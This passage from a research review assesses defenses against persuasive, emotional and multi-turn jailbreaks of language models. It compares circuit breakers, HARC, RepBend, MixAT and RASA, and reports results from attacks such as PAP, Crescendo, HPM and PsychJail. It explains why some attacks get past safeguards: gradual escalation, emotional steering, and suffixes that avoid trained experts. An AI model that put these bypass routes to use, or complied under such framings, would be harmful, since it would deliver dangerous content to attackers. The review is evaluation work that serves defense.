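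If the four cosines are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.35. If the first cosine were 0.8, the score would fall to about 0.08. Training starts with the two best layers and increases to four over the first 1,000 steps. Because the adapters change the activations, the method remeasures the directions every 200 steps and blends 30% of each new direction with 70% of the old one.

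Although the paper calls this coupling, no term in the loss links the two signals directly. Training raises each signal separately on harmful examples and lowers each on harmless ones, so they come to occur together. The directions became more alike after training, both in the trained layers (25 to 28 on Llama) and in later layers. DAN and PAIR prompts moved into the region of plain harmful requests, but CodeAttack prompts stayed with the harmless ones.

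Chua and colleagues say the exception arises because CodeAttack's activations lie almost at right angles to both directions, leaving the loss little to amplify. The formula doesn't support this explanation well, because a cosine changes fastest when two vectors are at right angles. The training data contained none of the PAIR or CodeAttack test prompts, so any protection had to carry over from other harmful requests. It may have carried over better to prompts that the model already processed much as it did those requests.

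Results from versions of HARC trained at only one position are some evidence that different attacks need different protection. Chua and colleagues scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, training only on the prompt gave 0.08 against PAIR and 0.27 against CodeAttack, while training only on the answer gave 0.11 and 0.22. This fits the finding that some sign of CodeAttack's harm appears only in the answer. On Qwen-2.5-7B, however, prompt-only training did better against both attacks. Training at both positions didn't consistently make either model more robust than training at one, but it did reduce refusals of safe prompts.

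Anyone who can retrain the model can undo HARC with about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against attackers who know how it works. They also acknowledge that HARC has no signal to use when the model represents both the request and its own answer as harmless.

### Emotional tone and the tendency to refuse

These experiments treat persuasion as one category, although a sad story and an appeal to authority may affect a model differently. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied emotion directly, using two dimensions from psychology. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to agitated. Anger and sadness both have negative valence, but anger has much higher arousal. The researchers use these terms for patterns in text and activations, and don't claim that models feel anything.

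They found the two axes in Llama 3.1-8B as follows:

1. Take GoEmotions, a collection of 211,225 texts labeled with 27 emotions or as neutral, and keep those with a single label.
2. For each emotion, subtract the average activation on neutral texts from the average on texts with that emotion.
3. Ask the model to rate the valence and arousal of each emotion word from −1 to 1.
4. Find the combinations of the main patterns in the 27 emotion vectors that best predict these ratings, then make the two resulting axes orthogonal.

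The emotions formed a rough circle on these axes, much as they do in a standard psychological model of emotion. The valence axis correlated well with human ratings of 44,728 words (0.71). The correlation for arousal was only 0.23, perhaps because a single word barely indicates how agitated a situation is.

Even so, arousal had the more consistent effect on refusal. Without steering, Llama refused 86.5% of HarmBench requests. Adding a moderate amount of arousal (a strength of 0.30) lowered this to 59.5%, and subtracting the same amount raised it to 93.5%. Steering in random directions hardly changed the refusal rate. The largest effect was a drop to about 5% at a strength of 0.45, but 29% to 71% of outputs under arousal steering at that strength were no longer normal text. The result for Qwen3-14B is cleaner because fewer than 1% of outputs broke down. Its refusal rate rose from 67.0% to 95.5%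 as arousal went from high to low.

High arousal also made Llama agree more often with users' stated opinions. On one set of political questions, agreement rose from 78% to 84% with added arousal and fell to 61% with reduced arousal. The axis therefore seems to affect the model's general tendency to go along with users, which many persuasive prompts try to exploit.

Sun and colleagues propose that this happens partly through individual words. Refusals often begin with phrases such as "I can't", while compliant answers often begin with "Here" or "Yes". In the model's activation space, typical refusal words lie toward the unpleasant, calm side, and typical compliance words lie toward the pleasant side. Shifting the activations toward one side makes the words on that side more likely. With a shift of strength 0.30, the probability that the answer would begin with a typical refusal word fell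 from 89.6% to 65.4%.

To test whether the words matter, the researchers froze the scores of 21 such words at their starting values throughout the answer. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing 21 random words had no effect. Random words are a weak control, though, because most are unlikely to appear in an answer anyway. Still, the result suggests that emotional steering can change refusal without changing how the model represents the request. If so, an emotional appeal could suppress refusal and leave the harmfulness signal intact, but the study did not measure that signal.

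Emotional wording in the prompt had a different effect from steering. When Sun and colleagues put negative emotional phrases before the test requests, every phrase moved the activations toward the unpleasant and calm side, and the phrase with the largest shift raised refusals by 30%. An emotional prompt therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more compliant, and some may make it less so.

### Does a stressful context weaken refusal?

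*FreakOut-LLM* (Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stressful text can affect refusal even when it is unrelated to the harmful request. The researchers put a short first-person story in the system prompt, then sent one of 520 plain harmful requests from AdvBench as the user's message. Five stories described stressful events, such as an ambush or a hurricane, and six were relaxing. They also used two neutral texts of similar length, one about a two-chamber legislature and the other giving vacuum cleaner instructions.

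Across ten models, the attack success rate was 2.61% after the stressful stories, 1.58% after the neutral texts, 1.61% after the relaxing ones and 1.81% with no system prompt. The stressful stories led to about one more success per 100 requests than the neutral texts, a relative increase of 65.2%, which is the paper's headline figure. This result comes from only five stressful stories and two neutral texts, with the same requests repeated under each, so the statistical tests probably overstate its certainty.

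The effect was statistically significant on five models. It was largest in relative terms on Qwen3-8B, where the success rate tripled from 1.25% to 3.77%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini showed no significant change, though they complied so rarely that the test might have missed a small effect.

The researchers also calculated how likely five open models were to give distressed answers to standard psychological questionnaires after each story. The correlations between average distress scores and attack success were above 0.70, though much of this reflects the difference between stressful stories and the rest. Higher distress scores did not reliably come with more compliance. The longer version of a military story scored highest on three of the four distress questionnaires, yet its attack success rate was 2.85%, the lowest of any stressful story and below that of one relaxing story (3.04%).

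Stressful prompts can also affect abilities other than refusal. *StressPrompt* (2025) reports that models followed instructions and reasoned best when prompts were moderately stressful. A change in compliance after a stressful story might therefore come partly from a change in how well the model follows any instruction.

Negative phrases raised refusals in one emotion study, while stressful stories lowered them in the other. Arousal could explain the difference. The negative phrases moved activations toward calm, whereas a story about an ambush might move them toward agitation. Kuznetsov and colleagues did not examine activations, so this is only a hypothesis, but it would be easy to test on Llama 3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B, which both teams used. Measuring the harmfulness direction at the same time would show whether the stories weaken the model's representation of harm or only its tendency to refuse.

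## How well do these defenses resist persuasive prompts when tested?

Circuit breakers stopped nearly all the harm from a standard set of persuasive prompts on one Llama model, but only about a third of it on a Qwen model of similar size. Both results come from *HARC*, in which Chua and colleagues tested their own method alongside circuit breakers, RepBend, CAST (conditional activation steering) and two kinds of refusal training.

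For the persuasion test, they used 100 prompts from the published PAP set, aimed at harmful requests in JailbreakBench. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1, for a refusal, to 5, for full compliance. The researchers then rescaled the average:

harmfulness = (average score − 1) / 4.

If 90 answers score 1 and 10 score 5, the average is 1.4 and the harmfulness is 0.10. The result is the same if 60 answers score 1 and 40 score 2, although none of those answers contains much dangerous material. The paper labels these figures attack success rates, but they don't measure the share of requests a model answered.

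| Version of the model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.655 | 0.728 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on refusals | 0.037 | 0.275 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 0.040 | 0.397 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.035 | 0.483 |
| RepBend | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| CAST | 0.488 | 0.688 |
| HARC | 0.010 | 0.040 |

Small differences in this table mean very little. On Llama, the 100 answers from the circuit-breaker model scored about 14 points above the minimum in total, compared with about 15 for supervised fine-tuning and 16 for DPO. Scoring two or three answers slightly differently could reverse that order.

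### Circuit breakers and ordinary refusal training

The problem with Qwen seems to extend beyond persuasion. Circuit breakers lowered the harmfulness of answers to PAIR, the automated rewriting attack, only from 0.748 to 0.515. They didn't help against DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested stories (0.637 before and 0.647 after).

When the Llama settings for representation rerouting (RR) barely reduced the attacks on Qwen, Chua and colleagues raised the strength α from 10 to 32, the training steps from 150 to 500 and the batch size from 16 to 64. Another choice of layers or data might have worked better. Qwen represents harm in its own answers to PAIR, so RR should have had something to disrupt, and HARC, which trains on that same signal, lowered the persuasion score to 0.040. RR therefore more likely failed because its training did not reach the relevant activations than because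 Qwen lacked them.

Supervised fine-tuning did about as well as circuit breakers on Llama and clearly better on Qwen. Its refusals carried over to persuasive prompts quite well, even though its training data paired plain harmful requests with refusals and contained no persuasive framings. This is surprising because refusal training is usually criticized for teaching a model to refuse only the framings it has seen. The refusals did not carry over to requests disguised as code, where fine-tuning made Llama's answers more harmful than before (0.455, up from 0.350).

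Some of that resistance to persuasion came from a general reluctance to answer. In a separate experiment, Chua and colleagues added a training term that kept the fine-tuned model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. Llama then refused far fewer harmless prompts, but its harmfulness score under persuasion rose from 0.037 to 0.130. Qwen's score rose from 0.275 to 0.360. On Llama, refusal training matched circuit breakers only when the model also refused many harmless requests. On Qwen, refusal training with the extra term still did better than circuit breakers.

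The same experiment is the best evidence that training a model's internal states adds something beyond training on refusals alone. HARC adds losses that raise the harmfulness and refusal signals to this restrained refusal training, using the same training data throughout. Chua and colleagues measured the following persuasion scores as they added each part.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
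|---|---|---|
| Refusals, with harmless answers preserved | 0.130 | 0.360 |
| The same, plus signals in the prompt | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| The same, plus signals in the answer | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| The same, plus both (HARC) | 0.010 | 0.040 |

Acting on either position was enough on Llama. Acting on both helped on Qwen, but these are single training runs, and the gap between 0.090 and 0.040 is only about 20 points over 100 answers.

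### Was the test fair to the other methods?

Chua and colleagues retrained the competing methods themselves, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. The team trained HARC three times with different random seeds, and its results varied little, but they trained each of the other methods only once.

The comparison may have favoured circuit breakers because the retrained version had seen disguised harmful requests in training, quite possibly including persuasive ones. Zou and colleagues argued that RR needs no examples of attacks, and they trained it on plain harmful requests and answers. According to the appendix of *HARC*, the retrained version instead drew its harmful examples from the adversarial part of WildJailbreak, a public collection built from jailbreak tactics that people had used in practice. *HARC* reports a check that the test prompts did not appear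 in the training data for HARC, supervised fine-tuning or DPO, but no such check for circuit breakers. The low score on Llama is therefore weak evidence that RR works against framings absent from its training data.

RepBend has the lowest scores in the table, but its retrained Llama model also refused 87.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, and its retrained Qwen model refused all of them. A model that refuses nearly everything will also refuse persuasive prompts, so the low scores are not a sign of a good defense.

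This conflicts with the claim by Yousefpour and colleagues that RepBend causes a negligible loss of usability. Chua and colleagues rewrote the training code from the published description, so their version may differ from the original. Their paper also gives the loss with squared distances, while the original algorithm uses unsquared ones. If their code also squared the distances, it would have pushed harmful activations harder the further they moved, instead of with constant strength. That could explain why a model would refuse everything, but the difference may be only in notation.

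CAST barely helped on Qwen and reduced harmfulness by about a quarter on Llama. Persuasive framings may have kept CAST's switch off by making prompts look harmless, but the refusal vector or its strength could also explain the weak results. The description of the setup covers only the vector, which was built from 100 harmless questions and applied with a fixed strength, and gives no details of the condition that should trigger it.

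The tests used a fixed set of persuasive prompts and did not revise them when a defended model refused. A low score therefore means that a model resists those existing prompts, but a user who keeps adjusting the appeal could succeed considerably more often.

### Larger models and combined training

HARC also lowered persuasion scores on much larger models, from 0.788 to 0.005 on Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.647 to 0.095 on Qwen-2.5-72B. The paper suggests that larger models comply more with jailbreaks because they understand them better. The Llama results fit this, since the undefended 8B model scored 0.655, but the larger Qwen model was less susceptible to persuasion than the smaller one. This part of the comparison includes no other defenses, so it does not show how well circuit breakers would work on models of this size.

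More safety training after HARC had mixed results. When Chua and colleagues added DPO, the persuasion score fell to zero on Llama but rose from 0.040 to 0.270 on Qwen. They don't explain the increase. Deliberate fine-tuning easily removes the link HARC creates between harmfulness and refusal, so DPO may have weakened it too. A developer who adds one of these defenses partway through training would need to test the model again at the end.

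### Training on persuasive rewrites

A developer could also put persuasion into the training data. *MixAT* (2025) combines this with the kind of numerical disturbance used in latent adversarial training (LAT). Half the training batches use plain harmful requests, and the other half use persuasive rewrites of such requests, with techniques chosen at random from Zeng and colleagues' 40. An adversary then disturbs the vectors that represent either kind of input, and the model learns to refuse.

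For a rewritten request, the model trains against every point of the form

x′ + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where x′ is the input vector of the rewrite, and δ and ε are the disturbance and its norm bound, as in LAT. Suppose a plain request sits at (0, 0), a persuasive rewrite of it sits at (3, 0), and ε is 1. Disturbing the plain request can never reach a similar rewrite at (3.5, 0), because that point is too far away. Disturbing the known rewrite can. This is a practical answer to the main doubt about LAT, that persuasive language may move a model's activations further than the trained bound.

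The tests used 40 harmful requests from HarmBench and ten persuasion techniques. The table shows the percentage of requests on which PAP succeeded. "Rewrites only" means training on persuasive prompts without numerical disturbance, and the LAT column shows versions trained specifically for the MixAT paper.

| Model | No defense | Input-vector disturbance only | LAT | Rewrites only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
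| Zephyr-7B | 87.5 | 25.0 | 62.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.5 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.0 | 27.5 | not tested | 35.0 | 0.0 |

LAT made persuasive prompts less successful, but many still worked. They succeeded 22.5% of the time against the public Llama-3 LAT model released by Sheshadri and colleagues, somewhat less often than against the retrained one. The researchers could not reproduce the public model's overall robustness with the published code. On Zephyr, a second version of LAT lowered the success rate to 30.0%, but that model also refused most of the harmless XSTest prompts.

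With only 40 requests, each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and chance has a large effect on intermediate rates. When the researchers generated the attacks three times against the same Zephyr model with input-vector training, PAP succeeded on 40.0%, 22.5% and 32.5% of requests, while its success rate against MixAT was zero every time. In a test with 240 requests, PAP's success rate was 76.7% against the original Zephyr, 38.3% with input-vector training and 2.5% with MixAT. MixAT's advantage is therefore well established, but the ranking of the methods below it remains uncertain.

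The models with rates of zero stored their weights in a compressed 4-bit form to save memory. When the researchers trained and ran Zephyr without compression, PAP succeeded on 10.0% of requests against MixAT and 52.5% against input-vector training. MixAT was also a little weaker on Mistral-7B, where PAP succeeded on 7.5% of requests.

Adding a small amount of persuasive training data greatly reduced PAP's success rate. Without any, PAP succeeded on 47.5% of requests to a Zephyr model trained on the shorter schedule that MixAT uses. The rate fell to 12.5% when a tenth of the batches contained persuasive rewrites, and to 2.5% when three-tenths did. The rewrites worked best when the researchers generated new ones against the model throughout training. Generating them all in advance against the original model raised the PAP rate from zero to 7.5% on Zephyr and 12.5% on Llama-3.

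Training on persuasion alone gave much narrower protection. Zephyr trained only on persuasive rewrites resisted PAP almost completely, but computer-optimised suffixes still succeeded on 55.0% of requests and handwritten jailbreaks on 57.5%. Training against optimised suffixes did not ensure resistance to persuasion either. R2D2, which uses this approach, stopped all such attacks on Zephyr, but PAP still succeeded on 65.0% of requests.

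MixAT's protection extended further, to two automated rewriting attacks that its training did not include. On the four models in the table, PAIR succeeded on at most 7.5% of requests and TAP on at most 5.0%. On a fifth model, Mistral-7B, however, PAIR succeeded on 25.0% and TAP on 22.5%. Hu and colleagues' diffusion attack also succeeded against MixAT most of the time.

The PAP results don't show whether MixAT would resist an unfamiliar kind of appeal, because its training used every technique in the taxonomy. A fairer test would, for example, train a model on logical and authority appeals, then attack it with emotional ones. *MixAT* doesn't include such a test or circuit breakers. The two papers also measure success differently, so comparing their figures doesn't show which defense is better.

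### Does protection carry over between kinds of attack?

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on one kind of jailbreak at a time and tested them on the others, which is closer to a test of unfamiliar framings.

Their models have a different structure from the ones discussed so far. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Training could make such a model refuse by changing the experts that produce harmful answers, or by sending harmful requests to other experts that already tend to refuse. Liang and colleagues suspected that the second kind of safety would break easily. Their method, RASA, works as follows:

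1. Pair each harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that it answers.
2. For every expert, subtract how often it is active on the refused requests from how often it is active on the jailbreaks. An expert that is active on 10% of the former and 40% of the latter scores 0.30.
3. Hold the router fixed, and train only the experts with the highest scores, about 10% to 15% of each layer, to refuse the jailbreaks.
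4. Hold the experts fixed, and train the router to treat a jailbreak much as it treats the plain request.

RASA repeats this cycle three times. It trains the model to give ordinary refusals, so it is closer to refusal training than to circuit breakers, but it uses the model's internal activity to decide which weights to change.

The tests used 100 AdvBench requests that were not in the training data, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. For persuasive prompts, the table shows the percentage of answers that the judge did not consider harmless. FlipAttack disguises a request by reordering its text.

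| Attack used in training | OLMoE-1B-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76 | 91 |
| FlipAttack | 80 | 82 |
| DeepInception | 84 | 81 |
| Persuasion | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 2 | 0 |

Training on persuasive prompts defended against them almost perfectly, while training on either of the other attacks hardly helped on Qwen and made OLMoE slightly worse. Liang and colleagues' persuasion results don't support their claim of consistent improvements on unseen attacks. Even training on DeepInception, which is also written in fluent language and relies on a story, did not protect the models against persuasion.

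Protection carried over to new harmful requests. On requests from StrongREJECT, a separate collection, an OLMoE model trained on persuasion gave harmful answers to 4% of persuasive prompts, compared with 80% for the original model. Training on FlipAttack or DeepInception again made almost no difference, at 82% and 78%. The model trained on all three attacks gave harmful answers to 13%. These models seem to have learned to resist persuasion as a type of prompt, across many topics, without learning to resist disguised requests in general.

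A possible reason is that RASA selected partly different experts for each attack. The set for persuasion had an overlap of 0.31 with the set for FlipAttack and 0.35 with the set for DeepInception, where overlap is the number of experts two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. Random sets would overlap by about 0.07, so the attacks do have something in common. But if the sets are similar in size, training on either of the other attacks would miss about half of the experts that RASA selected for persuasion.

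In tests by Liang and colleagues, two existing methods for mixture-of-experts models did little against persuasive prompts. Suppressing unsafe experts while the model runs left 73% of OLMoE's answers and 89% of Qwen's harmful. Keeping the router close to a safe model's during training left 70% and 87% harmful, respectively. The tests did not include circuit breakers or LAT.

A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave similar results. It rated 93% of the answers to persuasive prompts harmless for the OLMoE model trained on all three attacks, compared with 98% for the first judge, GPT-4o mini. The success rate of persuasion before this training is less certain. An appendix to the paper puts it at 49.6% for the original OLMoE and 78.6% for the original Qwen, both well below the figures in the main results, and doesn't explain the difference.

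### Safety that depends on routing

Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model also stopped every persuasive prompt on OLMoE. To find out how, Liang and colleagues recorded which experts the original model used while reading each prompt. They then forced the fine-tuned model to use the same experts while reading the prompt, but let it write its answer normally.

The model with ordinary fine-tuning gave harmless answers to 100% of the persuasive prompts using its own routing, but to only 55% when the original routing was restored. Much of its safety therefore came from sending persuasive prompts to different experts. Some also came from changes to the experts themselves, because 55% is still well above the original model's 24%. With RASA, restoring the original routing lowered the rate only from 100% to 96%.

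The test favors RASA because RASA trains its experts with the router fixed and then keeps the routing of jailbreaks close to that of plain requests, so restoring the original routing changes less. On persuasive prompts, RASA's routing shifted only about a fifth as far from the original as the fine-tuned model's did. Also, a user who can only type messages can't force the model to use particular experts.

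A further experiment suggests that attackers might be able to exploit this weakness in practice. Researchers optimised suffixes to make OLMoE comply while avoiding the experts that RASA had trained. The attack succeeded 85% of the time on the original model, 60% after ordinary fine-tuning and 12% with RASA. It requires full access to the model and produces odd-looking text, so it provides little evidence about whether a persuasive message could also bypass those experts. It does show that two models with identical scores on a fixed set of persuasive prompts can differ greatly in how well they resist a determined attacker.

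### Emotional appeals

None of these three papers breaks down its results by persuasion technique. *HARC* gives one score for PAP, *MixAT* gives one success rate, and Liang and colleagues give one figure for persuasion as a whole. They don't measure how well circuit breakers, LAT or any of the other defenses resist appeals to pity, guilt or distress.

A defense could have a good overall score and still be seriously weak against emotional prompts. Only three of the 40 techniques belong to the taxonomy's emotion-based strategy. If the 100 prompts in Chua and colleagues' test were spread evenly over the techniques, seven or eight of them would be emotional. The circuit-breaker model's overall score of 0.035 on Llama could then reflect a score of about 0.47 on the emotional prompts and zero on the rest. HARC's overall score was 0.010, so its score on the emotional prompts could be as high as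 0.13.

There is no particular reason to think the failures are concentrated in this way, but emotional appeals may affect a model differently from expert endorsements or logical arguments. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, arousal changed Llama's tendency to refuse even when the request stayed the same. Researchers who already have the answers to these PAP prompts could check with fairly little work by sorting the answers by technique and scoring each group separately. They would need more than seven or eight emotional prompts to get a reliable figure.

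## Does acting on harmful outputs end the contest over framings?

Acting on harmful outputs probably does not end the contest over framings. Circuit breakers work against many framings that never appeared in their training data, but a conversation that approaches a harmful subject gradually can still get past them. In that case, the model represents a harmful answer much as it would a harmless one, so little in the representation triggers the defense.

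If the defense depended only on the harmful output, developers would not need to keep up with each new framing attackers devise, whether it relies on guilt, flattery or a fake emergency. How far this holds depends on how framings affect a model's activations and on what counts as a harmful output.

### The argument for attack independence

Zou and colleagues state their case briefly. It amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

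1. To write a harmful answer, a model must pass through internal states that training can target.
2. Those states do not depend on the framing that led to the answer.
3. Developers can identify harmful outputs well enough to cover them in training.
4. Training on harmful outputs therefore protects the model against every framing, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.

"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" says that the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". This can't be literally true, because a transformer's activation at each token of the answer depends on all the tokens before it. A sad story at the start of the prompt can therefore affect the activations even in the last line of the answer.

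The argument can survive without literal independence, however. Let h(a, f) be the activations when the model writes answer a after framing f, and let R be the region of activation space in which the circuit breaker trips. The literal claim is that

h(a, f) = h(a, g) for any two framings f and g.

A weaker claim would be enough:

h(a, f) enters R for every harmful answer a and every framing f that an attacker can find.

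A framing could then move the activations far without helping the attacker, as long as they still entered R before the answer contained anything useful.

There are good reasons to expect something like this. Harmful answers vary much less than the appeals people use to get them. Instructions for making a particular drug include roughly the same ingredients and steps whether the user begged for them or claimed to be a chemist. The attacker also has to avoid R throughout the answer, since tripping the breaker once can ruin the rest. The best evidence comes from *HARC*, which found that Llama's harmfulness signal returned strongly during answers to PAIR prompts, even though the model had represented the prompts as harmless.

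However, Zou and colleagues limit their claims to single-turn conversations and to "generically harmful" information, meaning content that a model should never produce for anyone. Both limits exclude common situations.

### Conversations that build up over several turns

Crescendo is an attack that begins with harmless questions and builds on the model's answers to move gradually toward a harmful request. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested it on Llama-3-8B and its public circuit-breaker version. They chose ten harmful objectives that both models refused when asked directly. An automated attacker then made 20 attempts at each objective, with up to ten turns and ten retries per attempt.

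The attack succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against the circuit-breaker model, only slightly less often than against the original model. Zou and colleagues reported a much lower average of 3.8%, but they used different requests, judges and numbers of tries. The comparison with the original model is more informative because both models faced the same attack. The exact rate is uncertain because the automated judge's verdicts did not always match the researchers' own definition of success.

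To find out why the attack worked, the researchers carried out five successful conversations by hand and examined the activations as follows:

1. Take the final harmful answer from a conversation and keep its text fixed.
2. Place different amounts of the conversation before it, from the last question alone up to the full exchange.
3. Record the activations at every token of the answer each time.
4. Use a probe to measure what share of those tokens the model represents as harmful.

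Because the answer never changes, any change in its activations must come from the text before it, so the experiment directly tests whether the internal state depends on the framing. The probes were small neural networks trained on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges from the circuit-breaker training data. They classified more than 99% of tokens correctly on single-turn examples not used in training.

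The share of tokens that the probes classified as harmful generally fell as the researchers restored more of the conversation. Most of the drop usually came from adding one earlier exchange. With the full conversation, the answer's activations were closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same thing, the same answer's activations shifted toward the harmful examples.

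Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model may keep complying because each message in the conversation lacks explicit harmful context, so the model keeps representing the exchange as harmless. By the last turn, it may have all the context it needs to write the harmful answer.

When the researchers passed the whole conversation to the model as a single user message, the probe results were nearly identical. The effect therefore seems to come from the surrounding text, regardless of how many turns it spans or whether the model wrote part of it. A long persuasive story in one message might have a similar effect, but none of these conversations was designed to test emotional appeals.

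Five conversations are a small sample, and the researchers selected them because the attack had worked. The probes were also trained only on single-turn exchanges, so a long conversation might have produced activations unlike those in training, which the probes happened to label harmless. The circuit breaker failed to stop the answers under either explanation, but placing an unrelated, innocent conversation before the same answers would help to tell the explanations apart.

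Human testers had already found this weakness. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), researchers hired experts to attack models through an ordinary chat interface. Against four defenses, the experts succeeded markedly more often than six automated attacks did. The published successful attacks comprise 537 conversations, with an average of 5.4 prompts each. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the testers bypassed circuit breakers, among other defenses. The testers also recovered hazardous biological knowledge from a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that Zou and colleagues built on. These models date from 2024, so the study is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how common it is today.

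This evidence counts against Zou and colleagues' reason for expecting circuit breakers to protect against unseen attacks. If the state behind a harmful output were independent of how the user obtained it, ten messages should work no better than one. The evidence does not contradict the success rates in the original circuit-breaker paper, because Zou and colleagues did not claim to have solved multi-turn attacks.

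### Training on conversations

Developers can respond by adding conversations to the training data. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for circuit breakers and several other methods, using harmful requests from a collection of 1,680 multi-turn dialogues. They tested the models against the multi-turn attacks Crescendo, ActorAttack and RedQueen.

Their own method adds a third loss to the two used in representation rerouting (RR). It is meant for harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as what a drug does to the body. Lu and colleagues found that the activations for such questions and their answers often lie close to harmful ones, so a defense that disrupts harmful activations disrupts these too. The extra loss is

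separation loss = ReLU( cos( new activation on a refusal, original activation on a borderline harmless answer ) ).

Like RR's rerouting loss, this loss reaches zero when the two sets of activations are at a right angle. It uses refusals because, according to the paper, the other losses move most harmful activations toward those of refusals. Pushing refusal activations away from those of borderline harmless answers should therefore push the harmful activations away too.

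The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, in percent. The last column averages the over-refusal rates from four tests of harmless requests.

| Training | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 9.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on refusals | 19.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 37.2 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 17.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 26.7 |
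| Circuit breakers | 16.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 34.8 |
| X-Boundary | 16.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 14.8 |

Circuit breakers can resist conversations that escalate gradually if their training includes examples of them. The separation loss that Lu and colleagues added in X-Boundary did not make circuit breakers more robust. On Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, slightly more attacks succeeded against X-Boundary than against circuit breakers, by one to four percentage points. The loss was meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, and models trained with X-Boundary refused far fewer of them.

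These rates are not comparable with the 54.2% that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured. Crescendo succeeded only 34% of the time against the undefended Llama here, so this version of the test was much easier to resist. All the Crescendo rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 attempts per model, so the difference between 8% and 10% would be a single conversation.

Much of the improvement on Llama seems to come from the new multi-turn examples, since ordinary fine-tuning on refusals did about as well as circuit breakers when both used them. On Mistral, circuit breakers were clearly better, reducing ActorAttack's success rate from 70.0% to 15.0%, while fine-tuning reduced it to 37.5%. Acting on the activations can therefore add protection, but how much depends on the model.

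The new data also mean that developers must collect some attacks, which Zou and colleagues wanted to avoid. This is still easier than keeping up with every new appeal, because the protection carried over between types of conversation. The training dialogues came from the same research as ActorAttack, but training on them also made RedQueen and Crescendo, which other teams had designed, much less successful. Nobody knows whether the protection would extend to a conversation in which the user builds sympathy or a sense of friendship over weeks.

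### Psychological attacks over several turns

Two recent attacks combine persuasion with conversation, which makes them especially relevant to emotional jailbreaks. Their developers did not test either one against circuit breakers, latent adversarial training or activation steering.

Liu and Lin (2025) introduced Human-like Psychological Manipulation (HPM) in *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems*. HPM estimates a model's apparent personality from its answers to harmless questions, then applies a matching form of social pressure in conversation. Liu and Lin report an average success rate of 88.1% across five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, but their figures for the individual models average 89.9%.

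They tested four defenses, all of which work through the prompt. Two remind the model of its safety goals, and two add protective text found by an optimiser. Even with the most effective defense, the average attack success rate was 82.7%. This is a poor result for prompt-based defenses, but it doesn't show how a model with altered activations would respond.

HPM's personality matching and extra turns may contribute less than its headline success rate suggests. PAP, the standard set of persuasive rewrites, averaged about 86% on the same five models, four points below HPM. Liu and Lin describe HPM as changing the model's psychological state, but they infer that state from the model's answers and did not measure activations. Their results therefore don't show whether HPM hides the harm from the model, as Crescendo seems to, or only suppresses refusal.

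For the second attack, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026, *PsychJail*) trained a small language model to choose among 40 persuasion techniques over up to five turns, adjusting to the target's replies. The attack succeeded on an average of 87.3% of harmful requests across four open models, all of which had ordinary safety training and no added defense.

Although *PsychJail* describes a multi-turn attack, most of its successes came on the first message. On Llama-3.1-8B, the first message succeeded on 67% of requests, and the rate reached 80% by the third turn. The later turns mattered more on Mistral-7B, where success rose from 63% to 94%. That increase could come as much from the extra attempts as from mounting pressure.

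The techniques that worked also differed between models. On Llama, messages using a logical appeal succeeded 53% of the time, those using storytelling 38%, and those appealing to shared values 2%. Techniques based on relationships and commitments contributed noticeably only on Mistral. Feng and colleagues warn that these rates don't prove what each technique causes, because the attacker chose when to use it and never tried 13 of the 40 techniques. Still, defending against appeals one at a time is harder when an automated attacker learns what works on each model. This strengthens the case for acting on outputs, if that can be made to work.

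Circuit breakers might do reasonably well against PsychJail's first messages on Llama, since they stopped most of the harm from PAP there. It is harder to predict how well they would work against HPM and longer conversations, which put much more context before the harmful answer. Researchers could settle this by running PsychJail and HPM against the public circuit-breaker models, preferably after retraining PsychJail's attacker on those models so that it could adapt.

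### When the harm depends on who is asking

The argument also assumes that a harmful answer is recognisable as harmful. This is reasonable for instructions to make a nerve agent, which a public chatbot should not give to anyone. Many other answers are harmful only because of who is asking or what they intend to do.

Suppose a user asks how to find someone's current address. The answer could help a person serving court papers, a woman looking for her lost brother, or a violent man looking for the wife who left him. The model could give all three the same text. If its activations depended only on that text, as the strict form of attack independence requires, they would be the same for all three users, and a circuit breaker would have to interrupt all three answers or none.

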